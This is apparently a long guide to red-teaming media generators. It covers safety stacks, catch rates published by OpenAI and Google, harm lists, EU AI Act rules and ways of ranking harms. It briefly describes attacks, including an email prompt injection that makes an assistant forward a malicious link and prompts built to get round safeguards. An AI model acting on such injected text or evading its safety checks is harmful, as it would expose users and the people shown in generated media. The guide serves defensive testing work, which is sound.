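# Red-teaming image, voice and video generators: testing for harm in light of a tool's purpose and users

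## What it means to red-team an image, voice or video generator

Red-teaming an AI product means deliberately searching it for harmful behaviour. The tester may act as a hostile user who wants something forbidden, or as an ordinary user who meets a failure by accident. Media generators make images, video, speech or other audio from a user's written description, photograph or recording. Developers red-team these products before release, and outsiders often test them afterwards. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. At that rate, a failure that occurred once in a million pictures would occur about 4,000 times a week.

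Published definitions differ on whom the tester imitates. The US standards agency NIST doesn't specify this in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which calls the practice "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Veo*, Google's technical report on the Veo 3 video generator, defines it more narrowly as adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team imitates both attackers and people with no bad intent.

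The wider reading of red-teaming, which includes harm that occurs without an attack, is more useful for media generators. One risk Google lists for Veo 3 is that a user asks for a video of a civil conflict and gets extreme gore. That person is a benign user, someone with no harmful aim who may still receive harmful output. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this failure is probably worse than an attacker extracting the same content.

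### Where the word came from

The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought the idea into computing by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

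AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the following August, thousands had signed up to test eight language models in a competition co-hosted by the White House at the hacker conference DEF CON. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, the Georgetown research centre CSET objected that the term's meaning had changed. A security red team tries to break into a building or a network as a real intruder would. Typing awkward requests into a chatbot is closer to stress-testing software, and people had begun to use "red-teaming" for every kind of AI testing. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it red-teamed a product unless they also know who did the testing and which part of the product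 the testers could access.

### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator to put a beach behind them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sets out the stages such a request passes through. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a released system, its risks and how it was tested.)

1. A language model compares the written request with the developer's policy before anything reaches the image model. If the request breaks the policy, the product refuses.
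2. A separate monitor, which OpenAI trained to reason about both pictures and text, examines the uploaded photograph together with the instruction. It needs both, because an innocent photograph and a mild-sounding instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
3. The image model makes the picture.
4. The monitor examines the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

Together these protections form the safety stack. A video product needs more of them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator that also produced sound, lists checks on video frames, written descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the audio. A transcript doesn't record how a speaker sounds, so a check that uses only transcripts can find a threat in a clip but cannot detect that the voice resembles a particular politician's.

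Developers sometimes document one part of a stack separately. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document similar to a system card but shorter, for a classifier designed to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including generated material where the law covers it. The card covers the classifier's intended uses and known limitations.

The figures in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) show why a system checks the same request several times, because OpenAI measured each layer of checks separately. It wrote prompts to provoke forbidden pictures, let the model generate, and had a grader decide which results broke the rules. A grader can be a person or a model; OpenAI used a model and took the consensus of ten judgements on each picture. OpenAI then worked out which of the rule-breaking pictures each check would have stopped, both in the standard mode and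 in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it draws.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
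| Of these, both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Share of all pictures with a safe outcome | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In standard mode, the prompt check was weaker than the image check, but it stopped 60 pictures that the image check let through. The safeguards' recall, the share of rule-breaking outputs they catch, was clearly lower in thinking mode. But OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn bad requests into acceptable pictures, so it made far fewer bad ones to begin with, and the two modes ended up almost equally safe. Thinking mode would therefore look more dangerous than standard mode if judged by recall alone, and safer if the model were tested without its safeguards.

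### Three places to probe

A tester can work on the bare model, on the model inside its safety stack, or on the whole product.

Testing a model without safeguards shows what it can produce. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which tries to carry out whatever the user asks, and then put the results through the production safety stack. This method gives testers plenty of violations to test the safety checks on. The thinking mode of Images 2.0, by contrast, produced so few that OpenAI had to rerun its prompts to collect enough to measure. OpenAI also used the Sora 2 exercise to look for over-refusal, where the checks block content that the rules allow, such as a medical illustration that a nudity filter stops.

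With the stack in place, a tester meets roughly what an outside attacker would, but cannot tell from the final screen alone how much the protection depends on blocking. In OpenAI's test of one of the two Images 2.5 models, about 0.5% of hostile sexual prompts and 0.4% of hateful ones ended with a forbidden picture on the screen. The stack blocked 89% of the sexual prompts, and only 10% produced a harmless picture, compared with 88% of the hateful prompts. Protection against sexual images therefore depended almost entirely on the blocks, so a fault in them would matter much more there than for hate.

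The whole product includes everything around the generator. Sora 2 launched as an app with a feed, comments, profiles and messaging, and with a "cameo" feature that let users consent to the use of their face and voice. OpenAI had outside testers stress-test these product-level safeguards as well as the video generation. Some questions arise only at this level, such as whether a withdrawn consent takes effect and whether a clip that is acceptable for an adult's private use can turn up in a teenager's feed.

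In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), estimated from a sample that Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, in 11 days that followed the introduction of one-click image editing. The estimate cannot separate the effect of this feature from that of the model. Still, someone who tested the model alone, without the editing button or X's feed, would learn little about how fast such images might spread.

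Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar view from their own operations. They argue that an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the finished product, and that a test that ignores the ordinary software around the model will miss real weaknesses. In one video-processing application, their team found that an outdated component, unrelated to the AI model, could let a malicious upload reach internal company resources.

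Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to have a much larger role. Red teams would start when someone proposes a product, by asking whether it needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Their complaint that developers mostly test models they have already built seems fair, since so much of the published evidence consists of prompts and blocking rates. But if red-teaming covers every critical question anyone asks about a product, the term becomes as vague as CSET feared. CSET would keep red-teaming as one phase in a broader testing process.

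### Red-teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. Google used one to test Veo 3 for demographic bias. It generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and sorted the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. The model tended to generate people with lighter skin when the prompt did not mention race. Because the items and scoring are fixed, Google can repeat the test on its next model and compare the results.

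Benchmarks are poor at finding harms that nobody has thought of yet. "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" is one of eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from testing more than 100 Microsoft products. They argue that benchmarks measure existing notions of harm. When a model gains a new ability, somebody has to explore what people could do with it before anyone can write test items. For example, to explore whether a persuasive language model could run scams on its own, the team built a proof of concept that connected one to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A list of forbidden sentences would not have uncovered that risk, because it came from combining the parts.

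A red team's findings can then become the next benchmark. OpenAI gathered the hostile prompts for its Sora 2 evaluation through red-teaming and turned the graded results into an automated test. Google used red-teaming throughout Veo's development to help decide what later evaluations should cover. This process has to be repeated because products change. OpenAI cautions that its Images 2.5 results hold for a fixed test set and the particular safeguards it evaluated. Images 2.6 then added the ability to make animated GIFs, and a set of prompts written for still pictures would include none about movement.

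The two methods also support different claims. A red team that gets one harmful video has proved that the failure is possible, but as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, it may not know how often the same prompt would produce it or which other prompts would. It also can't easily compare two products, because skilled testers follow whatever looks promising and won't test both the same way. In practice the methods overlap. The Microsoft team once tested an image generator for gender bias using prompts about secretaries and bosses that didn't specify gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. This was close to a small benchmark, except that the testers designed it for the system they were testing.

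### Why media differ from text

The secretary example depends on the fact that a picture of a boss normally has to show the boss's sex, age and skin colour, which a sentence can leave out. The generator fills in whatever the user didn't specify, so benign users can receive a stereotype they never asked for. Video adds gestures and ways of moving, which, as Google notes, can exaggerate a stereotype further.

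Risk grows with realism, because the improvement that lets a designer produce a convincing product photograph also makes a fake news photograph more convincing. OpenAI named more believable deepfakes of real people, places and events as the new safety challenge of both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. The danger still depends on what a given tool does well. Google found in testing that Veo 3 could turn a still image into quite good deepfakes, though dedicated deepfake tools produced better ones and offered more control. Veo 3 also tended toward cinematic camera work, which made it poorly suited to producing the rough-looking footage that a blackmailer might want.

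Much of the harm falls on people who never use the product. A likeness is a recognisable copy of a real person's appearance or voice, such as a cloned voice that the person's family would mistake for the real one. The depicted person is whoever's face, body or voice appears in the output, whether or not they have an account. If a student makes a fake nude of a classmate, the classmate is the depicted person, and the picture is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent. The student may be satisfied with the result, so the developer will not find the harm by looking at user complaints or satisfaction scores. Making such a picture is outside the intended use of a general-purpose photo editor, where intended use means what the developer says the product is for. It is still a foreseeable misuse, which is one that a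 developer can reasonably expect from ordinary human behaviour.

Finally, elements that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Google gives the example of the caption "image of a pig", which becomes an insult when paired with a video of a person from a marginalised group. A tester who checked the caption and the video separately would pass both, so Google used a classifier that takes in text and video at once. This works only while the two are together inside the product. If a user downloads a harmless clip and adds the caption somewhere else, checks on the request and the output cannot catch it. OpenAI acknowledges for Sora 2 that some deceptive content depends so heavily on context that classifiers cannot easily detect it. It partly addressed this by marking the videos themselves, with a visible moving watermark on downloads and embedded data about their origin.

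## Working out what the tool is for and whom it affects

Before anyone writes a hostile prompt, the red team should write down what the product is for, where people will use it and whom its output can reach. A page or two is enough to start. A team that skips this step tends to begin with the attacks it already knows, and may end up with a long list of successful attacks that have little to do with the people the product could hurt.

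Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that organisers mostly gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour and analyse the results. This routine leaves open whose interests the exercise protects and who decides what counts as bad behaviour. If nobody raises those questions, the testers settle them by default, and testers working at a text box will mostly think of harms to other people using one.

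### Starting from the possible damage

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to list the harms that could occur in the real world, then work backwards to the ways someone might cause them. They think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack methods. Because these harms are hard to predict, they suggest asking what the system can do and where people will apply it.

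The question about abilities lets a team drop some tests. A small language model with only a rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need testing for help with weapons. A speech product that offers stock voices and accepts no recordings doesn't need testing for voice cloning unless the developer later lets users upload recordings. Useful abilities can also create risks. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 language models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which made them more helpful but possibly also more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their safety training. An image editor that keeps a face accurate through ten rounds of changes is more useful for both restoring family photographs and faking evidence.

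The harm a model can do depends on how it is used as well as on its abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a mistake by the same language model could do far more harm when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. They add that a system needn't be state of the art to hurt someone.

Microsoft's team records each test using a five-part scheme. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to a hypothetical app that turns a parent's idea into an illustrated book.

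| Part | Meaning | Entry for the invented app |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or application under test | Photo upload, image model, safety checks and finished book |
| Actor | The person the tester imitates, hostile or not | A father making a bedtime story |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of an attempt, the methods, and the steps for repeating it | One ordinary request for a story about visiting Grandma in hospital |
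| Weakness | Whatever makes the failure possible | Checks that look for gore and nudity but not for frightening pictures |
| Impact | The harm that follows | A four-year-old sees a picture in which Grandma looks dead |

If the tester instead plays a stranger who uploads a photograph of somebody else's child, every entry below "system" changes. Real records are often more complicated than this one, since one attempt may combine several methods, exploit several weaknesses and cause more than one kind of harm. They also have to make sense to people who weren't at the test, since Microsoft's red team, for example, leaves fixing the problems it finds to the product teams.

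The scheme has no entry for the victim, which matters for media generators. The actor need not be the victim, or even a user of the product. In one of Microsoft's examples, a scammer sends an email that gets the recipient's AI assistant to pass on a malicious link when it summarises the inbox. The scammer never opens the assistant. In the record of its automated voice scam, the team names a scammer as the actor and then writes that the "user" falls victim, although the person deceived is at the other end of the call. A team testing a media generator would do well to add a sixth entry for the people affected. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave room for this, since they invite other red teams to treat the scheme as modular and concede that such frameworks are often too restrictive.

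### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The most exact definition of what a product is for comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, "intended purpose" means the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The purpose comes from what the company has written in its instructions, technical documents, and promotional or sales material. If a photo app's terms forbid undressing people but its adverts promise to do it, a tester should take the adverts as evidence of what the app is for.

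"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Red teams can easily overlook the interaction with other systems. For example, someone may create a harmless portrait with an image generator, animate it with a second tool, add a cloned voice from a third and post the result through an automated account. Developers do not have to imagine every possible misuse, but they could hardly call a misuse unforeseeable when users of a rival product have already engaged in it.

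These definitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, left both unchanged but gave foreseeable misuse a new role. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or that generate CSAM. A provider can break the ban in two ways:

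- It sells a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- It sells a system that makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A general-purpose photo editor will normally fall outside the first case, but it can fall within the second however it is marketed. The legislators added that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. To show this, a developer will need a record of the misuse it foresaw and what it did in response.

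The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban took effect. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in sensitive fields, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A red team that relies on an older summary of the Act may therefore miss the ban and prepare for other duties more than a year too early.

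In the United States, the corresponding guidance is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping, which most organisations would do before measuring, means documenting the system's intended purposes, the settings in which people will use it, the types of users and their expectations, and the possible effects on individuals, communities and society. An organisation should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to build the product.

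The European definition of purpose starts from what the company wrote. NIST's companion guide also considers what people actually do with the product, which is usually more informative for a tester. NIST's *Map* says developers should expect widely used AI tools to be reused, repurposed and possibly misused "regardless of intentions". The guide lists the intended, prospective and actual settings separately, and it recommends reviewing "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug for a use the regulator hasn't approved.

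NIST is revising this framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The part about purposes, settings and users mentions none of these by name, so it may well stay. The next part, which calls for a demographically diverse mapping team, seems more likely to change. Whatever NIST removes, a red team still has to plan for the people a convincing fake video will deceive.

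NIST's newer work also favours testing that fits the product. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method, published in August 2026, for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

### Four groups of people

Testers need to work out whom a media generator affects in more detail than they would for most software. Suppose someone uses a video tool to make a clip in which a local restaurant owner appears to insult her customers, and posts it in a neighbourhood group.

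The user is the person who made the clip. The restaurant owner is the person depicted. The neighbours who watch it are the audience, and some of them will believe it and eat elsewhere. Other people are affected because the output represents their work or group. If the clip gives the owner an exaggerated foreign accent, it may also harm others from her community. A film-maker is affected in this way if the tool imitates their style.

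A survey of satisfied users would miss the restaurant owner and the classmate in a fake nude. It would also miss the audience, such as the owner's neighbours, who watched the clip on another company's site. They probably don't know which tool produced it, so they wouldn't know where to complain.

Grok's image editing raised the same problem on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it produced millions of sexualised images. A developer who counted only satisfied requests would see strong demand. The people in the pictures had to object in other ways, and politicians eventually responded. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the European ban as a direct result of the Grok scandal.

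European law already protects people other than the user. The new ban depends on whether the depicted person consents, regardless of what the user wants. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake depends partly on the audience, because it covers content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The same picture of a flooded street can be a storyboard in a film studio but deceive people in a local news feed during a storm. A tester can't tell which it is from the picture alone, and has to write down who is likely to see it and what they will take it for.

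People whose work or group is represented in the output are harder to identify. Some of them use the product, so a few of their complaints will reach the developer. For example, a woman who asks for a picture of a boss and keeps getting men may object. But an illustrator who refuses to use AI tools will not appear in the usage data, even if thousands of users ask for pictures in her style. Members of a group will also disagree about some things, so one spokesperson's approval is only weak evidence that the others approve.

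The four groups are roles, and one person can have several of them. A six-year-old who uploads a photograph of himself to the picture-book app and reads the result is a user, a depicted person and part of the audience. An adult who gives a video app permission to use her face may be happy with her own clips and horrified by those her friends make of her.

NIST recommends involving potentially affected communities while mapping, to a degree that depends on the risk. Singh and colleagues complain that public red-teaming events let people judge only systems that developers have already built, when participants have little power to change them. Developers could change a photo-upload button more easily if they asked people who have suffered image abuse about it while it was still a sketch.

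### Hostile and benign actors

Testers work differently depending on whether they are imitating a hostile or a benign user. They imitate a hostile user by persisting, rephrasing and combining features until a safeguard fails. For a benign user, they send ordinary requests many times and look for the occasional bad result. The gender-bias test of an image generator used the second approach, and Microsoft recorded its actor as an "average user".

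Singh and colleagues point out that people who test AI sometimes use "adversarial" to mean malicious and sometimes to mean any kind of stress-testing, including tests for bias or unreliability. So when a developer reports "adversarial testing", readers can't tell whether a tester used the product as a tired parent would.

In a passage about how safety researchers concentrate on attacks and overlook accidents, Bullwinkel and colleagues remark that the same harmful content is probably worse when a benign user receives it. They give no data for this, and whether it is right depends on who gets hurt.

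The claim is convincing when the user is the one harmed. Someone who asks for a pirate and gets a mutilated body did not choose to see it, unlike an attacker who spent an hour trying to get that picture. Some benign users are also vulnerable. Microsoft's team has played chatbot users who had lost a loved one or spoke of harming themselves, and is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidance for such tests. People in these situations will use media generators too, for example when a widow asks for a new picture of her husband.

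The AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Ordinary use can produce more harmful pictures than attacks do, because there is so much more of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are hostile. If one in ten hostile requests succeeds, attackers get 1,000 harmful pictures. If only one in 5,000 ordinary requests goes wrong, other users get about 2,000, even though the failure rate under attack is 500 times higher.

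The depicted person, by contrast, is often worse off when the user wanted the harmful image. A man might ask an image editor to put his colleague on a beach, and the tool might wrongly return a nude. If he meant no harm, he will probably delete the picture and may report it. If he wanted the nude, he may send the same file to the whole office, which would harm the colleague much more.

The effect on the audience is less clear. A propagandist will put a fake photograph where it does the most damage. But a teacher who wants an illustration of a historical event and gets what looks like an archive photograph may show it to her class in good faith. Her pupils have good reason to trust her, and neither she nor they will be checking for a fake.

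The claim therefore justifies testing ordinary use, which teams neglect, but it is a poor general rule for ranking harms. The tester has to record who suffers before deciding which case is worse. Under the new European ban, responsibility also depends on the party. An organisation does not break the ban merely by generating a forbidden picture by accident, but the tool's provider may have broken it if the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate.

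### One image model in three products

In this invented example, three companies use the same image model. One makes the picture-book app, which draws only in a watercolour style. The second is an advertising studio whose staff use the model through company accounts. The third sells access to the model through an interface that any developer can build into an app.

| | Children's picture-book app | Advertising studio | Open developer interface |
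|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Parents, and young children on a parent's tablet | Designers and account managers | Developers, and their customers, whom the provider never meets |
| Depicted people | The child, siblings, friends, grandparents | Hired models, clients' staff, some celebrities | Anyone whose photograph a customer can find |
| Audience | The family, perhaps a school class | The public, including children who pass a poster | Anyone online |
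| People represented | Families who rarely appear in picture books; illustrators | The kinds of people the adverts portray; photographers | Potentially any group and any artist |
| Likely misuse | Uploading another family's child; making a book that mocks a classmate | Reusing a model's face after the contract ends; exaggerating what a product does | Undressing apps; fake news pictures; false profile photographs |
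| First five tests | (1) Frightening pictures from ordinary stories; (2) stories about illness, death or divorce; (3) whether the app refuses unsafe changes to a child's photograph; (4) uploads of children from other families; (5) how it draws families when the parent gives no details | (1) Accidental resemblance to a celebrity; (2) use of a hired model's face in another campaign; (3) false before-and-after pictures; (4) stereotypes across a whole campaign; (5) close copies of a living artist's work | (1) Intimate edits of an adult's photograph; (2) deceptive pictures of public figures and events; (3) very large numbers of requests from one account; (4) whether a developer can weaken the safety checks; (5) harmful results from ordinary requests in several languages |
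| A test that can wait | Fake news photographs | What happens when a child uses the tool alone | Whether pictures suit a bedtime story |

The lists differ because the same mistake has different consequences. If the studio's tool produces a frightening picture, a designer deletes it and tries again, but if the picture-book app produces one, a child may be the first to notice it. An accidental resemblance to a famous actress hardly matters in a watercolour of somebody's aunt, but on a billboard it could persuade thousands of people that she endorses a face cream.

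The provider of the open interface has the hardest job because it knows the least about who will use its tool. It can't foresee every app that developers will build, so it has more reason to test for abuse that would be severe in almost any setting and to check whether its safeguards still work in someone else's product.

The last row needs as much care as the others. The picture-book company can postpone tests for fake news photographs because its app doesn't make photographs. This is a limit on ability of the kind Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, but the company can rely on it only if it holds, so someone should spend an afternoon checking that requests for realistic pictures still produce watercolours. The studio can postpone tests because its tool requires a login, but that stops being a good reason if staff begin sharing accounts with clients. The interface provider can postpone testing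 bedtime stories until a customer starts building something for children.

NIST recommends that organisations begin with the most significant risks and document those they will not or cannot measure. For each postponed test, the team could also note what would prompt them to run it sooner, such as a new photographic style or a new kind of customer.

### When a tool has no single purpose

Many media generators have more than one purpose, but everything above seems to depend on a product having just one. People use the same image tool for wedding invitations, biology diagrams and jokes about their boss. The AI Act calls a system that can serve a variety of purposes a "general-purpose AI system". A company could also use a purpose statement as an excuse, by declaring its generator a tool for professional designers, testing it with them, and treating harm from any other use as someone else's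 fault.

European law gives companies some reason to define their tools' purposes narrowly. An article in CEE Legal Matters, a legal trade publication, gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's company does so anyway. The customer may then have changed the system's intended purpose, and could take on the legal duties of a high-risk provider without realising it. One lawyer told the publication that these provisions could be a "massive time bomb". They have been postponed until at least December 2027. But the provisions determine who carries which legal duties, and a forbidden use can still hurt job applicants.

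The best answer to both objections is to look at how people use the product. NIST advises organisations to judge the likelihood and size of each effect from the expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and the views of people outside the development team. Before launch, the developer can study how people use earlier versions and competing products. During a limited trial, it can sort a sample of requests by what users seem to want and compare the result with the purpose it wrote down.

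Suppose the advertising studio does this and finds that 8% of requests come from staff making birthday cards with their colleagues' faces. Nobody planned for this use, and none of those colleagues signed a modeling contract. Making birthday cards is now part of the tool's purpose, even if the manual doesn't mention it, and the colleagues belong on the list of people depicted. Testers should also cover severe misuses, even those that account for a tiny share of requests.

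Usage logs record what someone asked for, but usually not where the picture went or how the person in it felt, so the developer also needs a way for people without accounts to report harm. Logs from before a new feature can't show how people will use it. A study of Grok requests from the month before one-click editing, for example, might have given little warning of the sexualised images that followed. For new features, the team has to go back to asking what the system can now do and whom it could harm. NIST adds that if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult, the organisation may consider not going ahead with the system.

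Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card for a video generator and editor, describes the tool's purpose very broadly. Its passage on intended use offers high-quality videos "from any input in a wide range of visual styles" and names no particular users or setting. The card also lists forbidden uses, which cover illegal activity, attacks on security, misinformation, and sexual, violent or hateful material. With a purpose this broad, Google DeepMind can't easily dismiss a harmful video as outside what the product is for, but the wording doesn't help a tester decide what to try first. Elsewhere the card mentions personalised teaching material and artificial training data for robots as possible benefits, and these two uses would need very different tests. A teaching video is shown to pupils and may include a real teacher, while a robotics laboratory's training clips may never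 reach the public.

The card distinguishes deliberate misuse from failures during benign use, and it reports that specialists outside the development team carried out red-teaming. It gives no results for either. Its most specific safety decision is about the model's ability to change what people in a video say, which Google DeepMind has restricted while it works out how to offer it safely. Such an edit would give the user what they wanted, but it could harm the person whose words were changed and anyone who believed the altered video.

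## Choosing which harms to test, and within what legal limits

Once a red team knows whom its product can affect, it can list the harms to look for. The list below fits most media generators. A team may drop or split rows, but it should record why, because harms left off the list won't be tested.

| Harm | Media it mainly concerns | Who suffers most directly |
|---|---|---|
| NCII | Images and video; sexual audio in a real person's voice | The depicted person |
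| CSAM | Images and video | Children, including past victims whose likeness offenders reuse |
| Impersonation and fraud | Voice and video; forged documents as images | Whoever pays, and the person imitated |
| Political deception | All | Voters, and the politician shown |
| Harassment and hate | All, sometimes through a picture and caption together | The person or group attacked |
| Extremism | Propaganda pictures, videos, speeches and songs | People the movement recruits or attacks |
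| Self-harm | Images and video; conversations with voice assistants | Vulnerable users and viewers |
| Graphic violence | Images, and video with sound | Viewers, and the families of real victims |
| Dangerous instructions in picture form | Labelled diagrams and video tutorials | The public |
| Stereotyping | People in images and video; accents in speech | The group represented |
| Shocking output from an innocent request | All | The user |
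| Over-refusal | All | Users with a legitimate purpose |

One output can fall into several harm categories. A fake nude of a mayoral candidate is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), harassment and possibly political deception, so the team should log it under all three.

A product's limits can justify leaving a harm out of testing. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, wrote in its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 that its audio output carries no risk of child sexual exploitation, because it consists mainly of sound effects and instrument riffs. The picture-book app's team still has to consider CSAM despite the app's watercolour style, because UK law also covers "prohibited images" of children, which need not look like photographs.

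### What OpenAI and Google leave out

Developers' lists differ from this one and from each other. The table compares OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, its earlier card for Sora 2, and Google's report on Veo 3. "Figures" means the company published numerical results, "tested" means it reported a test without figures, and "named" means it mentioned the harm only as a risk or a rule.

| Harm | Images 2.5 | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
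|---|---|---|---|
| NCII | Figures, for sexual content as a whole | Figures, for nudity using a likeness | Tested, as deepfakes and explicit content |
| CSAM | Tested, as risks around minors | Named | Tested |
| Fraud | Not named | Named | Named |
| Political deception | Figures | Figures | Tested, as misinformation |
| Hate | Figures | Figures, combined with extremism | Tested |
| Extremism | Figures | Figures, combined with hate | Not named |
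| Self-harm | Figures | Figures | Not named |
| Graphic violence | Figures | Figures | Tested |
| Dangerous technical information | Tested | Not named | Tested |
| Stereotyping | Not named | Not named | Tested |
| Shocking output from an innocent request | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Over-refusal | Not named | Figures | Named |

Google applies company-wide safety rules to Veo, so it may have tested for self-harm and extremism, but readers can't tell whether it did. OpenAI has less excuse for not mentioning stereotyping, because its product constantly generates pictures of people. All of its test prompts for Images 2.5 were meant to provoke forbidden pictures, so the results also don't measure what an ordinary user might get by accident.

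Some of the categories in the Images 2.5 card are too broad to be useful. Under "sexual", a nude of an invented adult counts the same as a fake nude of somebody's colleague, though only the second depicts a real person without their consent. The Sora 2 card is better because it reports separate results for nudity with and without a real person's likeness. The Images 2.5 card also has an "Other" category that includes religious satire, compromising fabrications of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards. If the score for "Other" improves, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company is blocking more of these fabrications or more satire.

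Lists of forbidden content also miss harmful uses of otherwise acceptable content. A picture of a cracked phone screen breaks no rule about sex or violence, but a dishonest buyer can use it to claim a refund. OpenAI reports that it now judges outputs by the harm they are likely to do in real use instead of matching them against a taxonomy, which is a sensible change.

### Ranking the harms

No team can test every harm equally thoroughly, so it has to rank harms by how badly they hurt one person, how likely they are, whether they can be undone, and how many people they affect. Reversibility deserves its own score because it can distinguish harms that otherwise look similar. For example, a bank may refund money that a customer sent to a scammer who used a cloned voice, but nobody can recall a fake nude once a whole school has saved it.

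The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. They are listed in this order: severity, likelihood, difficulty of undoing the harm, and number of people affected. Both products use the same image model.

| Harm | Picture-book app | Open developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening picture from an ordinary request | 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 8 |
| Stereotyped people | 2 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 12 |
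| Intimate edit of an adult's photograph | 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 |
| Fake news picture | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13 |

Frightening pictures rank first for the app but last for the interface, because the interface's users are mostly adults. Intimate edits rank third for the app but first for the interface, because the interface produces realistic photographs and any customer could build an undressing app on it.

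The totals are less scientific than they look. CSAM in the picture-book app might score 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, the same as a frightening picture, and hardly anyone would accept that. Multiplying the scores is worse, because it puts CSAM (16) below both frightening pictures (36) and stereotypes (18). Both methods fail because a low likelihood can offset extreme severity. It is better to decide first which harms the team must address whatever their score, and to use the scores only to divide the remaining hours.

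Likelihood and the number of people affected can be estimated partly from evidence. Thorn (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, found in 2025 that 17% of young people personally knew a victim, creator or sharer of a deepfake nude of a child. That figure doesn't measure how many were victims, since a whole class may know the same person, but it makes a likelihood score of 1 for this harm hard to justify in a photo editor that teenagers use.

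Such evidence goes out of date quickly. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on child abuse material, cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies it found about 13 the year before. A team that scored this risk for a video tool in January 2025 would have needed to score it again by December.

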